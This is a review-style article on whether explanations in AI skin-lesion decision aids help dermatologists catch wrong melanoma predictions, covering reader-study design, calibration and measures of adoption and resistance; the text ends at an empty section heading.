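# AI decision aids for skin-lesion diagnosis: do explanations help dermatologists catch the model's errors?

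## What a skin-lesion decision aid does and how clinicians test it

A skin-lesion decision aid is software that uses a trained model to suggest a diagnosis to a clinician from a photograph of a spot on the skin. The clinician decides whether to leave the lesion alone, monitor it, or remove it. Most of the research concerns melanoma, a cancer of the skin's pigment-producing cells that causes most deaths from skin cancer. Doctors most often confuse it with a nevus, an ordinary benign mole that grows from the same kind of cell. Mistaking a melanoma for a nevus lets the cancer keep growing, while the opposite error leads to unnecessary surgery and a scar.

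Dermatologists tell them apart using dermoscopy, in which they examine the lesion through a lit magnifying lens that shows structures below the skin surface. Dermoscopy is the standard of care, but Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, note that how well it works depends heavily on the examiner's experience. Decision aids usually analyze photographs taken through the same kind of lens.

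Many aids also show an explanation, meaning anything besides the predicted diagnosis and its probability that is intended to show why the model made the prediction. Explanations are meant to help dermatologists notice when a prediction has a poor basis.

### From photograph to suggestion

*Digital Dermatology* (Henkel, Bamarni and colleagues, 2026), a review for German dermatologists, describes one case in which a 53-year-old patient had a lesion on the back with an irregular border and uneven colour. A commercial program analysed a dermoscopic photograph of the lesion, taken at twentyfold magnification under polarised light. It returned a single score, 0.93, along with its threshold of 0.5, at or above which a score means "probably malignant". The lesion was a melanoma 0.6 mm thick.

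The program that turns the photograph into a number is usually a convolutional neural network (CNN), which passes the grid of pixel values through many layers of small filters. The early filters respond to edges and changes of colour, and the later ones to larger arrangements. Training on thousands of images with known diagnoses sets the filters. In a simple two-way design, the last layer produces one raw score, z, and a fixed formula, p = 1/(1 + e^−z), converts it to a value between 0 and 1. For example, a raw score of 2.6 becomes 0.93.

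Other aids choose among several diagnoses. Henkel and colleagues list the usual ones as melanoma, nevus, basal cell carcinoma, squamous cell carcinoma, actinic keratosis with Bowen's disease, and three benign groups. A related formula gives each class a score, and the scores add up to 1. Lymphoma of the skin, a rare disease, is not on the list, so unless the program can abstain, it will label the lymphoma as one of the listed diagnoses.

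The final number looks like a probability but often isn't a reliable one. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) note in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that the raw output of such networks is an unreliable measure of confidence, and they corrected theirs with temperature scaling. In the two-way case, this means dividing z by a constant before applying the formula. The constant is chosen so that, for example, about 80% of lesions scored around 0.8 are malignant. If the constant is 2, the score of 0.93 above drops to 0.79. The suggested diagnosis stays the same because both scores are above 0.5, but a doctor might respond to them differently.

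The threshold is also a choice, and a lower one catches more melanomas but causes more false alarms. Henkel and colleagues warn that coloured pen marks on the photographed skin can significantly impair the program's performance. They leave the final diagnosis to the physician.

### Scoring the answers

Researchers need a reference diagnosis to judge whether a model's suggestion was right. For melanoma, it comes from a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue from the lesion and a pathologist examines it under a microscope. A model prediction that disagrees with the reference diagnosis is wrong advice. Doctors don't biopsy every harmless mole, so for benign lesions some studies accept follow-up over time or agreement among experts instead. Others, like that of Chanda and colleagues, use only biopsied nevi, which skews the set toward moles that somebody had already found suspicious enough to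 remove.

Suppose a test set holds 100 lesions, 20 melanomas and 80 nevi, and the aid correctly flags 16 of the melanomas but wrongly flags 12 of the nevi. Its sensitivity, the share of melanomas it catches, is 16/20, or 80%. Its specificity, the share of nevi it correctly clears, is 68/80, or 85%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, 82.5%. Plain accuracy is similar, at 84%, but it can be misleading. A program that answered "nevus" every time would have a plain accuracy of 80% on this set without finding a single melanoma. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

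### The reader study

Nearly everything known about how clinicians use these aids comes from reader studies, experiments in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images with and without help. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) ran a simple one in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy in Dermoscopic Melanoma Image*. They drew 1,200 biopsy-verified images from a public archive and split them into twelve sets of 100, each with 50 melanomas and 50 nevi. Twelve board-certified German dermatologists received one set each. In the first round, they classified each lesion as benign or malignant and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. In the second round, they saw the same images with their earlier answer, the model's diagnosis and the model's confidence, and could change their diagnosis. No test image was in the training data of the model that classified it.

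The dermatologists' mean accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6% with the aid, but this was still below the 81.9% the model scored on its own. These averages don't show which answers the doctors changed, so researchers also need separate measures of reliance.

When readers see the same images twice, they may do better the second time because they remember the lesions or because a second look helps, even without a model. Researchers try to reduce these effects in various ways. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, a study at University Hospital Zurich, nine readers took a day's break and then saw the same 100 images rotated by 180 degrees. A systematic review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, lists a design in which readers assess 35 images unaided and then 35 new ones with the aid. Using new images removes the memory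 problem, but the second set may be easier or harder than the first.

Testing an explanation takes more than two rounds. Chanda and colleagues used three with their 116 clinicians: no help, then the model's diagnosis alone, then the diagnosis with its explanation. Only the change from the second round to the third shows the explanation's effect. The number of images also matters. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, an eye-tracking study, had 76 dermatologists read 16 images. A model that is right four times in five would give wrong advice on about three of them, which is too few to show much about how people handle mistakes.

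Researchers often make half the test images melanomas, mainly because melanomas are rare and measuring sensitivity requires enough of them. One missed melanoma lowers a reader's sensitivity by 33 percentage points if the set contains three melanomas, but by only two points if it contains 50. Chanda and colleagues tested on 100 melanomas and 100 nevi, although only about 22% of the biopsied lesions they drew from were melanomas. Some studies don't use an even split. In the reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, each batch of ten images contained two melanomas, three nevi and five other lesions.

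Testing the software on a set that is half melanomas makes its alarms look more reliable than they would be in a clinic, where melanomas are rarer. In a clinical study by Thomas and colleagues, one of those that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues reviewed, an early version of the software assessed 140 melanomas and 4,495 other lesions at one clinic. It caught 133 of the melanomas and produced 1,852 false positives, so only about 7% of its melanoma alarms were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 70% would be correct on a set that is half melanomas. Dermatologists who learn from such a reader study that alarms are usually correct would be wrong about alarms in a clinic like this one.

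Reader studies of this kind are also rare. In *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, Allen, Yawson and colleagues (2024) sorted papers on AI and melanoma diagnosis from 2019 and 2023. Only 3 of the 37 papers from 2019 and 3 of the 93 from 2023 compared dermatologists with and without the tool. Of the 2023 papers, 66 compared one model with another.

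### Four kinds of explanation

A heat map is a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most affected the model's prediction. A similar-case display shows the past images that the model rates as most similar to the current lesion, along with their known diagnoses. A feature-based explanation lists the established dermoscopic signs that the model detected, often with their location. A written explanation is a rationale that a language model generates in ordinary sentences.

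Allen and colleagues found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer. The most common technique was Grad-CAM, which computes heat maps.

A second distinction, independent of the first, is whether the explanation is post hoc or built into the model, and it probably matters more for catching errors. Most explanations are post hoc, meaning that developers train a classifier in the usual way and then use a separate procedure to work out what drove its answer. The model that Chanda and colleagues made has the explanation built in. It first predicts whether each of a list of signs is present, such as thick branched lines or black dots at the edge of the lesion, and then classifies the lesion as a melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma signs. If the model lists two signs and a dermatologist sees that one is absent, she knows that the diagnosis depended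 on a mistake. A post hoc explanation doesn't guarantee that what it shows is what the diagnosis depended on. It may highlight a region without identifying what in it mattered, which leaves the doctor to supply her own reason.

In a 2022 review that Chanda and colleagues cite, 27 of 29 studies of explainable AI on dermoscopic images used post hoc methods. This is largely because post hoc methods take less labour. Standard software libraries already include them, whereas the sign-based model needed 14 dermatologists to annotate 3,611 images by hand.

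### How good the models are in 2026

Anriot and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test of the models' accuracy, published in *JAMA Dermatology* in June as *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*. They tested 652 physicians and three models on random sets of 100 cases drawn from a pool of 1,117. Each case included a dermoscopic photograph, an ordinary photograph and some patient history, and the task was to choose among nine diagnostic categories. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of everyday practice.

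One of the models was an older CNN. The other two were versions of PanDerm, a foundation model, which is a large model that developers train on a broad collection of images and then adapt to particular tasks. The "unimodal" version used only the dermoscopic image, while the "multimodal" version also used the ordinary photograph and the patient data. The table's figure for readers in their first year comes from The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, and the other figures come from the abstract.

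| Reader or model | Mean accuracy, nine categories |
|---|---|
| Physicians, under 1 year of experience | 59.1% |
| Physicians, under 3 years | 68.2% |
| Physicians, over 10 years | 74.2% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
| Older CNN | 56.7% |
| PanDerm, image only | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, image plus clinical data | 66.3% |

The "under 3 years" row presumably covers readers with one to three years of experience, because it would otherwise be hard to reconcile with the row above it. The image-only model matched physicians with three to ten years of experience and scored two points below the most experienced group.

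The model looks stronger on the simpler question of whether a lesion is benign or malignant. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82, compared with 0.65 for the human readers, and it correctly classified 94% of benign lesions, compared with 65% for the physicians. But the most experienced readers had the highest sensitivity, so the model missed a larger share of cancers than they did. Some of the physicians' false alarms reflect deliberate caution, because a doctor who is unsure would rather remove a harmless mole than miss a melanoma.

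The extra clinical data made PanDerm worse, which surprised the researchers. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, quotes their likely explanation, that the training photographs were close-ups while the test photographs showed more distant, complicated scenes. They also noticed that the malignant lesions both versions missed were often acral (on the hands and feet), perhaps because public training sets hold few melanomas from those sites. Clinicians could learn to expect errors that cluster like this. The study is limited by its mostly French readers, its patients largely of European origin and its few images of darker skin. It also tested the models alone, without showing their answers to physicians.

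PanDerm's developers had reported stronger results in *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* (2024). They found that the model beat clinicians by 10.2% at detecting early melanoma from series of images taken over time, and improved clinicians' accuracy on dermoscopic images by 11%. Those were different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but the results from the harder case mix are less encouraging.

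Evidence from clinics is no more encouraging. Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled eleven prospective studies, in which researchers collected data from patients as they came in. AI alone had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and about 75% for dermatologists. Taken at face value, this means the software missed about one melanoma in five. But the pooled figure is a rough guide at best, because AI's sensitivity ranged from 16.4% to 100% across the studies, and nine of the eleven included only lesions that already looked suspicious or pigmented. Only one study reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with the aid.

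On the cases that Anriot and colleagues assembled, the best model chose the wrong category 28% of the time. A specialist with over ten years of experience who always copied the model would lose about two percentage points of accuracy. A first-year physician who did the same would gain about thirteen, but would still repeat the model's errors and have the least experience to notice them.

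## How to measure whether a clinician catches a wrong prediction

A clinician who copies the model can end up with nearly the same accuracy as one who weighs each suggestion. To tell them apart, researchers need to know the clinician's first answer, the model's suggestion and the clinician's final answer for every lesion. The first answer and the suggestion can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. In this invented example, a clinician and a model each label 100 lesions as melanoma or nevus.

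| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician first right | 60 | 10 |
| Clinician first wrong | 20 | 10 |

The clinician alone diagnoses 70 of 100 lesions correctly, and the model diagnoses 80 correctly. Their answers match on 70 lesions, and both are wrong on ten of those. On the other 30 their answers differ, and she has to decide, without knowing the reference diagnosis, whether to switch to the model's answer.

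### Adoption and resistance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that use only these disagreements. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures adoption of correct advice, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures resistance to wrong advice.

- Adoption = wrong first answers that she corrects ÷ wrong first answers on which the model was right
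- Resistance = right first answers that she keeps ÷ right first answers on which the model was wrong

Researchers need to measure both how often clinicians adopt the model's correct predictions and how often they resist its wrong ones, because a clinician can easily score 100% on either measure alone. One who always copies the model has perfect adoption and no resistance, and one who ignores it has the reverse.

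Suppose that two displays show her the same predictions with different explanations. With Display A, she adopts 50% of the correct advice and resists 80% of the wrong advice. She corrects 10 of her 20 mistakes and keeps 8 of her 10 right answers, so she finishes with 60 + 10 + 8 = 78 right. With Display B, she adopts 80% of the correct advice and resists 50% of the wrong advice, so she finishes with 60 + 16 + 5 = 81 right. The table assumes that she never changes an answer that matches the model's prediction.

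| Behaviour | Adoption | Resistance | Right at the end | Right answers lost | Final answers matching the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the model | 0% | 100% | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Display A | 50% | 80% | 78 | 2 | 82 |
| Display B | 80% | 50% | 81 | 5 | 91 |
| Always copies the model | 100% | 0% | 80 | 10 | 100 |
| Always knows who is right | 100% | 100% | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Display B gives higher accuracy, but wrong advice leads the clinician to abandon five right answers, compared with two with Display A. Yet only Display B passes Schemmer and colleagues' test for "appropriate reliance", which requires the human and the model together to beat either one alone.

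But Display B hasn't made her better at telling good advice from bad. When she and the model disagreed, Display A led her to switch to the model's answer in 50% of the cases where it was right and 20% of those where it was wrong. With Display B she switched in 80% and 50%, so the gap is 30 percentage points both times. She switches more often with Display B, which raises her score because the model is right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If she were stronger than the model, and right in 20 of the 30 herself, the same percentages would give 81 right answers with Display A and 78 with Display B. An explanation could therefore help beginners and harm experts even if it changed their behaviour in the same way.

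*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), a general comparison of explanation styles, found a pattern like Display B's in a real experiment. Adoption was higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features, and resistance was lower with examples than with no explanation.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, distinguish how often a person follows the model when the two disagree from how well the person chooses when to follow it. They also object to judging each decision only by its outcome. A doctor may accept a suggestion that had a 90% chance of being right but turns out to be wrong. The resistance measure counts this as a failure, which is reasonable for measuring harm but not for judging her decision.

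Both measures also leave out the ten lesions on which the clinician and the model make the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude all agreements because an unchanged answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgment. This omission matters when testing explanations, because a dermatologist who shares the model's wrong diagnosis might reconsider when the display points to a sign that isn't there, and neither percentage would count that correction. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes another scheme that counts all eight combinations of correct or wrong first answer, advice and final answer, including this one.

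### Recognising automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence contradicts it. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, expect it to appear as high adoption and near-zero resistance.

A clinician can have a good reason to produce that pattern, though. If she can't tell which of the 30 disagreements the model got wrong, her best policy is to switch every time. She will be right on 20 of them and finish with 80 correct answers, more than with Display A. Schemmer and colleagues argue more generally that when a model's errors are random, people should always follow either their own judgment or the model's, whichever is more accurate. They can only do better if the errors have some pattern, like the missed cancers on hands and feet that Anriot and colleagues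 noticed.

Low resistance alone doesn't establish automation bias. The evidence would be stronger if a dermatologist switched to the model's wrong answer despite being confident in her correct first answer or having already named a sign that contradicts the model.

### Why the usual measures fall short

Accuracy after advice is the most common measure in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) warn that accuracy can rise just because people follow the model more often, as with Display B. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. That difference could easily be due to chance, and there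 was no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Agreement with the model is even less informative, because it can stay almost the same while accuracy changes. With Display B, 91 of the clinician's final answers match the model's, and she gets 81 lesions right. If she always knew whether she or the model was right, 90 would match, and she would get 90 right.

Some researchers count only agreement with wrong predictions and call it over-reliance. This can mislead if the study doesn't record the clinician's diagnosis before she sees the prediction. In the example, the model is wrong on 20 lesions, and the clinician makes the same mistake on ten of them before she sees any advice. Those ten would count as over-reliance even if she never saw the model's predictions.

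A trust rating measures a person's attitude toward the whole system, whereas reliance is what the person does in a particular case. Schemmer and colleagues compare this to a bank customer who may distrust an adviser in general but still follow the adviser's recommendation on one decision. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of how much they relied on the system correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how often they followed its advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation between people.

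The experiment by Schemmer and colleagues shows that trust and behaviour can also change separately. They had 199 lay people judge whether hotel reviews were fake. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised adoption of its advice from about 30% to 39%, a result right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Average trust was almost unchanged, at 4.45 out of 7 without the highlights and 4.40 with them. Even if trust ratings predicted behaviour perfectly, they wouldn't measure whether the advice people followed was right.

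Asking people whether they understood an explanation doesn't reliably measure whether they can catch a wrong prediction. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 200 participants to predict a simulated model's decisions from explanations that varied in how accurately they marked what the decisions depended on. Participants' ratings of their understanding tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The participants weren't clinicians and the task used artificial line charts, but if the result carries over to clinicians, self-reports are least useful when an explanation is misleading.

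Confidence has a similar weakness. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of explanations in clinical software and found that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and diagnostic confidence. In the invented example, a clinician who feels reassured whenever the model agrees with her would become more confident about 60 right answers and ten wrong ones. Confidence is useful when researchers report it separately for right and wrong answers, since a helpful explanation should lower it for the wrong ones.

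### Calibrated probabilities and calibrated trust

A model's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the diagnosis turns out to be true. Researchers check this by grouping lesions with similar probabilities. If a model gives 50 lesions a melanoma probability of about 0.9 and 40 of them are melanomas, it is overconfident by about ten percentage points in that group.

Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing the model's raw score by a constant, the temperature T. To choose T, the developer takes lesions with known diagnoses that the model didn't train on and picks the value that gives the true diagnoses the highest probability overall. A T above 1 pulls predicted probabilities toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away. No probability crosses 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5, temperature scaling never corrects a wrong prediction. But it can make an overconfident mistake look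 less certain, which gives the doctor more reason to look again.

Calibration also depends on the mix of lesions. Suppose a developer chose T on a set that was half melanomas, and a lesion scores 0.79. That score means odds of just under 4 to 1 in favour of melanoma. The clinic that Thomas and colleagues studied had about 32 other lesions for every melanoma, so the odds there would be about 32 times lower, which is a probability of about 10%. This assumes that melanomas and harmless lesions look the same in both places. A dermatologist at that clinic who took 0.79 literally would greatly overestimate the chance of melanoma, even though the model had passed its calibration test.

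A clinician's trust is calibrated when it matches the model's accuracy. If the model gets 80 of 100 lesions right, a clinician who expects 95 trusts it too much, and one who expects 60 trusts it too little. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people the model's accuracy may correct such beliefs. But a dermatologist who knows that 20 of the 100 predictions are wrong still doesn't know which 20. To help her find them, an explanation would have to make her doubt those predictions more than the rest.

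### The shortage of wrong predictions

Measuring resistance takes many more readings than measuring accuracy. A model that is right 80% of the time makes about 2.4 mistakes in 12 images and 3.2 in 16. A mistake counts toward resistance only if the clinician was right at first. In the invented example, the clinician was right at first on half of the model's mistakes, which leaves fewer than two per reader.

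Suppose a luckier reader starts with the right answer on three lesions that the model gets wrong, and keeps it on two. Her resistance is 67%. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of cases. Here it gives 13% to 120%, but resistance can't exceed 100%. Wilson's method, which works better for small samples, gives 21% to 94%, so she might give in to anywhere from 6% to 79% of wrong suggestions.

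Researchers pool decisions from many readers, but the numbers remain small. Chanda, Wies and colleagues had 46 physicians answer 16 written dermatology questions each, for a total of 736 decisions. Only 48 of these tested resistance to the model's mistakes, and the 95% interval for the resistance rate ran from 51% to 78%. Adoption was tested in 171 decisions, and its interval was about half as wide. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a better model makes fewer mistakes for readers to resist.

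Gambetti and colleagues found that evaluations typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. If 24 readers were split into two equal groups and each reader saw 16 images, the rates in the invented example would give about 19 resistance decisions per group. If one group used Display A and the other Display B, the true difference in resistance would be 30 points, but the margin of error on the observed difference would be about 29 points. Most real differences between explanations are probably smaller, so a small study that finds no significant drop in resistance is weak evidence that an explanation is safe.

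Researchers would need about 350 relevant decisions to estimate a resistance of around 65% to within five percentage points. If one image in ten yields such a decision, that means 3,500 readings, or about 219 clinicians reading 16 images each.

Adding readers doesn't make up for having too few wrong predictions. If 100 dermatologists all see the same three, the study has up to 300 decisions about wrong advice but only three examples of it, and one of those may be so obvious that everybody rejects it. The study might estimate precisely how dermatologists respond to those three lesions but provide little evidence about how they would respond to the model's other mistakes. Giving different readers different images would help. It would also help to report missed melanomas separately from false alarms, since they harm patients in different ways, although this leaves even fewer relevant decisions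 in each group.

### Choosing a design

Researchers can show the same readers every version of the display in successive rounds, or give each version to a separate group. Successive rounds need fewer people because each reader is compared with herself. Chanda and colleagues used successive rounds with 116 clinicians, who each read 15 images, including one repeat, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026).

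In a two-step study, readers may change their diagnosis simply because they look at the case a second time, a limitation Chanda, Wies and colleagues acknowledge in their own study. Adding a third round for the explanation creates another problem, because some readers have already given up correct answers after seeing the model's suggestion without an explanation. If researchers measure only the changes between the second and third rounds, they test resistance to the model's wrong suggestions only among readers who have already resisted them once.

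Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of looking again by randomly assigning readers to separate groups. Schemmer and colleagues gave one group advice alone and the other advice with an explanation, and recorded a first answer in both. Any effect of looking again should be about equal in the two groups, so the difference between them reflects the explanation. This design needs more readers, which matters when the readers have to be dermatologists.

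To get wrong predictions, researchers can use a model's natural mistakes and include more of them than would normally occur. Schemmer and colleagues used a model that was 86% accurate, but they chose 16 reviews on which it was right eight times and wrong eight times. This gave each reader several times as many errors to catch as a random sample would. Final accuracy on such a set no longer indicates how people would do in practice, but adoption and resistance are still meaningful because each covers only one kind of disagreement. Researchers can then apply the two percentages to a realistic mix of cases, as in the invented example.

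That step assumes that people behave the same way when errors are common as when they are rare, which is doubtful. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on less skilled ones. Dermatologists who notice that half of the suggestions are wrong will probably become more suspicious than they would be in a clinic, so the study may overestimate how well they resist wrong suggestions.

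With planted errors, researchers can show the same image with the right diagnosis to some readers and the wrong one to others, which separates the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the lesion. About a third of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed simulated the AI instead of using a real one. A serious drawback for testing explanations is that someone has to invent the explanation for each planted error. A real model's mistake may come with a heat map that highlights the wrong spot or with one that looks plausible, and invented explanations can't be used to estimate how often each happens.

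Finally, researchers have to decide whether to ask participants for an answer before showing them the model's advice. They need this first answer to calculate adoption and resistance, and 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used a procedure with two or more steps. But Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their first answer, which would make them look more resistant than they are. They also note that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before seeing the advice.

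Where the software shows its suggestion immediately, a separate unaided group is a reasonable substitute for asking clinicians for a first answer. In the invented example, unaided clinicians would correctly diagnose 10 of the 20 lesions that the model misjudges, compared with 8 for those using Display A and 5 for those using Display B. The comparison shows the net harm from wrong advice, but it can't identify which clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis because of that advice.

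## What wrong predictions do to clinicians when no explanation is shown

An explanation is worth adding only if clinicians do better with it than with a bare suggestion, which is a diagnosis and usually a probability. On average, bare suggestions already help. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis* pooled ten studies and found that with a model's help, clinicians' sensitivity rose from 74.8% to 81.1% and their specificity from 81.5% to 86.1%. Dermatologists improved by about five percentage points in sensitivity and eight in specificity. Non-dermatologists, such as primary care physicians, nurse practitioners and medical students, improved by 13 points in sensitivity and 11 in specificity.

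These averages probably reflect mostly good advice, since the models were usually right. The review doesn't pool results for wrong advice, although it mentions two studies in which clinicians did worse when the model was wrong. *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology* reports that clinicians improved by 11 points with PanDerm, with gains of 17% for the least competent and 6% for the most competent. This improvement is just as hard to interpret, because PanDerm alone scored one point higher than the clinicians using it, so they would have done as well by copying it.

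### Replacing right predictions with wrong ones

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), a team led by Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler first measured the effect of good advice, then tested the effect of bad advice directly by giving it to readers. They recruited 302 readers from 41 countries through a web platform, including 169 board-certified dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Their model, a CNN, chose among seven diagnoses and was right on 80.3% of a public test set.

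Each reader diagnosed batches of 28 dermoscopic images, four for each of seven diagnoses, first alone and then with one kind of help. Some saw the model's probability for each diagnosis. Others saw a single probability that the lesion was malignant, a set of similar past images, or the percentage of earlier human readers who had chosen each diagnosis. The model's seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6% to 77.0%. Neither the similar images nor the single probability improved accuracy. The last result isn't surprising, because a single probability of malignancy doesn't tell a reader which of three malignant diagnoses to choose.

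The second experiment had 155 readers and used only the seven probabilities. Each test mixed seven images that came with the model's real output, two with altered output, and eight that patients had taken themselves. To alter the output, the researchers took images on which the model favoured the right diagnosis and rearranged the probabilities so that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis ranked highest. The median reader's accuracy rose by 9.5 percentage points with the real output and fell by 6.3 points with the altered output.

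Readers at every level of experience lost accuracy, from those with under a year of dermoscopy to those with more than ten. The most experienced group had only 14 readers, so the experiment can't reliably show whether experts lost less accuracy than beginners.

If readers started with about 64% of their answers right, as in the first experiment, a loss of 6.3 points would be roughly one right answer in ten. A real model's mistakes might do more damage than this, because a random wrong diagnosis is often implausible, such as a vascular lesion in place of a melanoma, and a reader can dismiss it easily. They might also do less, because real models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, while the altered output was presumably as confident as the correct output it replaced.

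Tschandl and colleagues concluded that readers who trust an aid enough to benefit from it are also vulnerable when it fails. They left open whether explanations could reduce that risk.

### How often dermatologists give up a right answer

Maron and colleagues had twelve dermatologists classify images as melanomas or nevi, and the wrong suggestions were the model's own mistakes. They recorded every combination of first answer and suggestion, so their results show directly how often the dermatologists adopted or resisted the model's suggestions. The figures below are averages across the twelve dermatologists.

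| First answer and suggestion | Share of images | Dermatologist switched | Model's confidence | Dermatologist's confidence, before and after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55% | 0% | 74.5% | 67.9%, 80.3% |
| Dermatologist wrong, model right | 27% | 46% | 65.4% | 60.8%, 46.0% |
| Dermatologist right, model wrong | 10% | 39% | 32.9% | 63.2%, 47.9% |
| Both wrong | 8% | 1% | 35.8% | 62.3%, 69.8% |

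The dermatologists adopted 46% of the correct advice and resisted 61% of the wrong advice. Out of every 100 images, they corrected about twelve of their own mistakes and changed about four right answers to wrong ones.

Maron and colleagues attribute the improvement partly to the dermatologists' ability to judge when to trust the model, but their data provide little support for this. The dermatologists switched in 46% of disagreements when the model was right and 39% when it was wrong. Each rate has a margin of error of more than ten percentage points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Most of the improvement came from the model being right in about 73% of disagreements.

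The dermatologists could have done better with the information already on the screen. When they disagreed with the model, its displayed confidence averaged 65% if it was right and 33% if it was wrong. They made some use of this, since its confidence averaged 63% when they switched to its answer and 54% when they didn't. But they still gave up four in ten of their right answers for the model's wrong ones, even though its wrong answers showed low confidence on average. To be worth the effort of making and reading, an explanation should help dermatologists catch mistakes that a well-displayed confidence score would not.

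Being misled by the model was the smallest source of the remaining errors. With the aid, the dermatologists still misdiagnosed about 26 images in 100. They had rejected correct advice on roughly 15 of those, made the same mistake as the model from the start on eight, and given up a right answer because of the model's advice on four. An explanation that only made them more sceptical could therefore lose more right answers than it saved.

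The twelve users were unusually well informed. All were coauthors of the paper, and they knew that half the images showed melanomas and that the model was about 80% accurate. They also received their results halfway through the aided round. In the second half, they adopted 52% of the correct advice, up from 39% in the first, but their sensitivity and specificity improved so little that the change could be due to chance.

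Other groups have behaved differently. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* summarizes a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists followed correct advice more than incorrect advice but relied little on the model overall. The participants in the paper's own experiment were mostly nurses judging short primary care cases. They accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, despite giving those recommendations lower trust ratings on average.

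### A task with fewer right answers to lose

Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, found much less harm from wrong suggestions. They showed photographs of inflammatory-looking diseases, such as eczema and Lyme disease, to 389 board-certified dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians, among others. Doctors wouldn't confuse these diseases with a mole, so the results are only indirect evidence about melanoma.

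Participants entered up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. If the model's suggestion wasn't among them, they could keep their list, add the suggestion, or make it their leading diagnosis. About half the participants used a model that was right 47% of the time. The rest used a version in which the researchers had corrected 65% of the model's mistakes by hand, raising its accuracy to 84%.

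Even the weaker model raised the accuracy of leading diagnoses, from 27% to 36% among dermatologists and from 13% to 22% among primary care physicians. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell by 1.2 percentage points in both groups, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. Participants replaced a correct leading diagnosis with a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of cases.

That 2% isn't comparable with the 39% that Maron and colleagues found. The 39% covers only cases in which the dermatologist was right at first, whereas the 2% appears to cover every case with a wrong suggestion, including the many in which the physician was already wrong. If dermatologists were right at first in 27% of those cases, 2% of all cases would be about 7% of their initial right answers. The true figure could be higher, because they were probably right less often than that on images the model got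 wrong.

Even so, these physicians seem to have been better at sticking to their correct diagnoses. One likely reason is that they could add a suggestion to the list without abandoning their own diagnosis. They also learned the correct diagnosis after each image, so those with the weaker model could see that it was often wrong. Physicians were easier to sway when all three of their diagnoses were wrong. In those cases, dermatologists made the wrong suggestion their leading diagnosis 10% of the time and primary care physicians 14%. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with another doesn't affect accuracy, but it could change the treatment.

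Groh and colleagues also compared the two models on 236 images for which both made the same suggestion. Dermatologists changed their list in 40% of cases with the weaker model and 47% with the stronger one, and primary care physicians did so in 54% and 61%. Since the suggestions were identical, the difference must have come from the physicians' experience with each model on other images. A more accurate model will make fewer mistakes, but if this pattern also holds for wrong suggestions, physicians will be less likely to catch each one.

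### Experience and confidence

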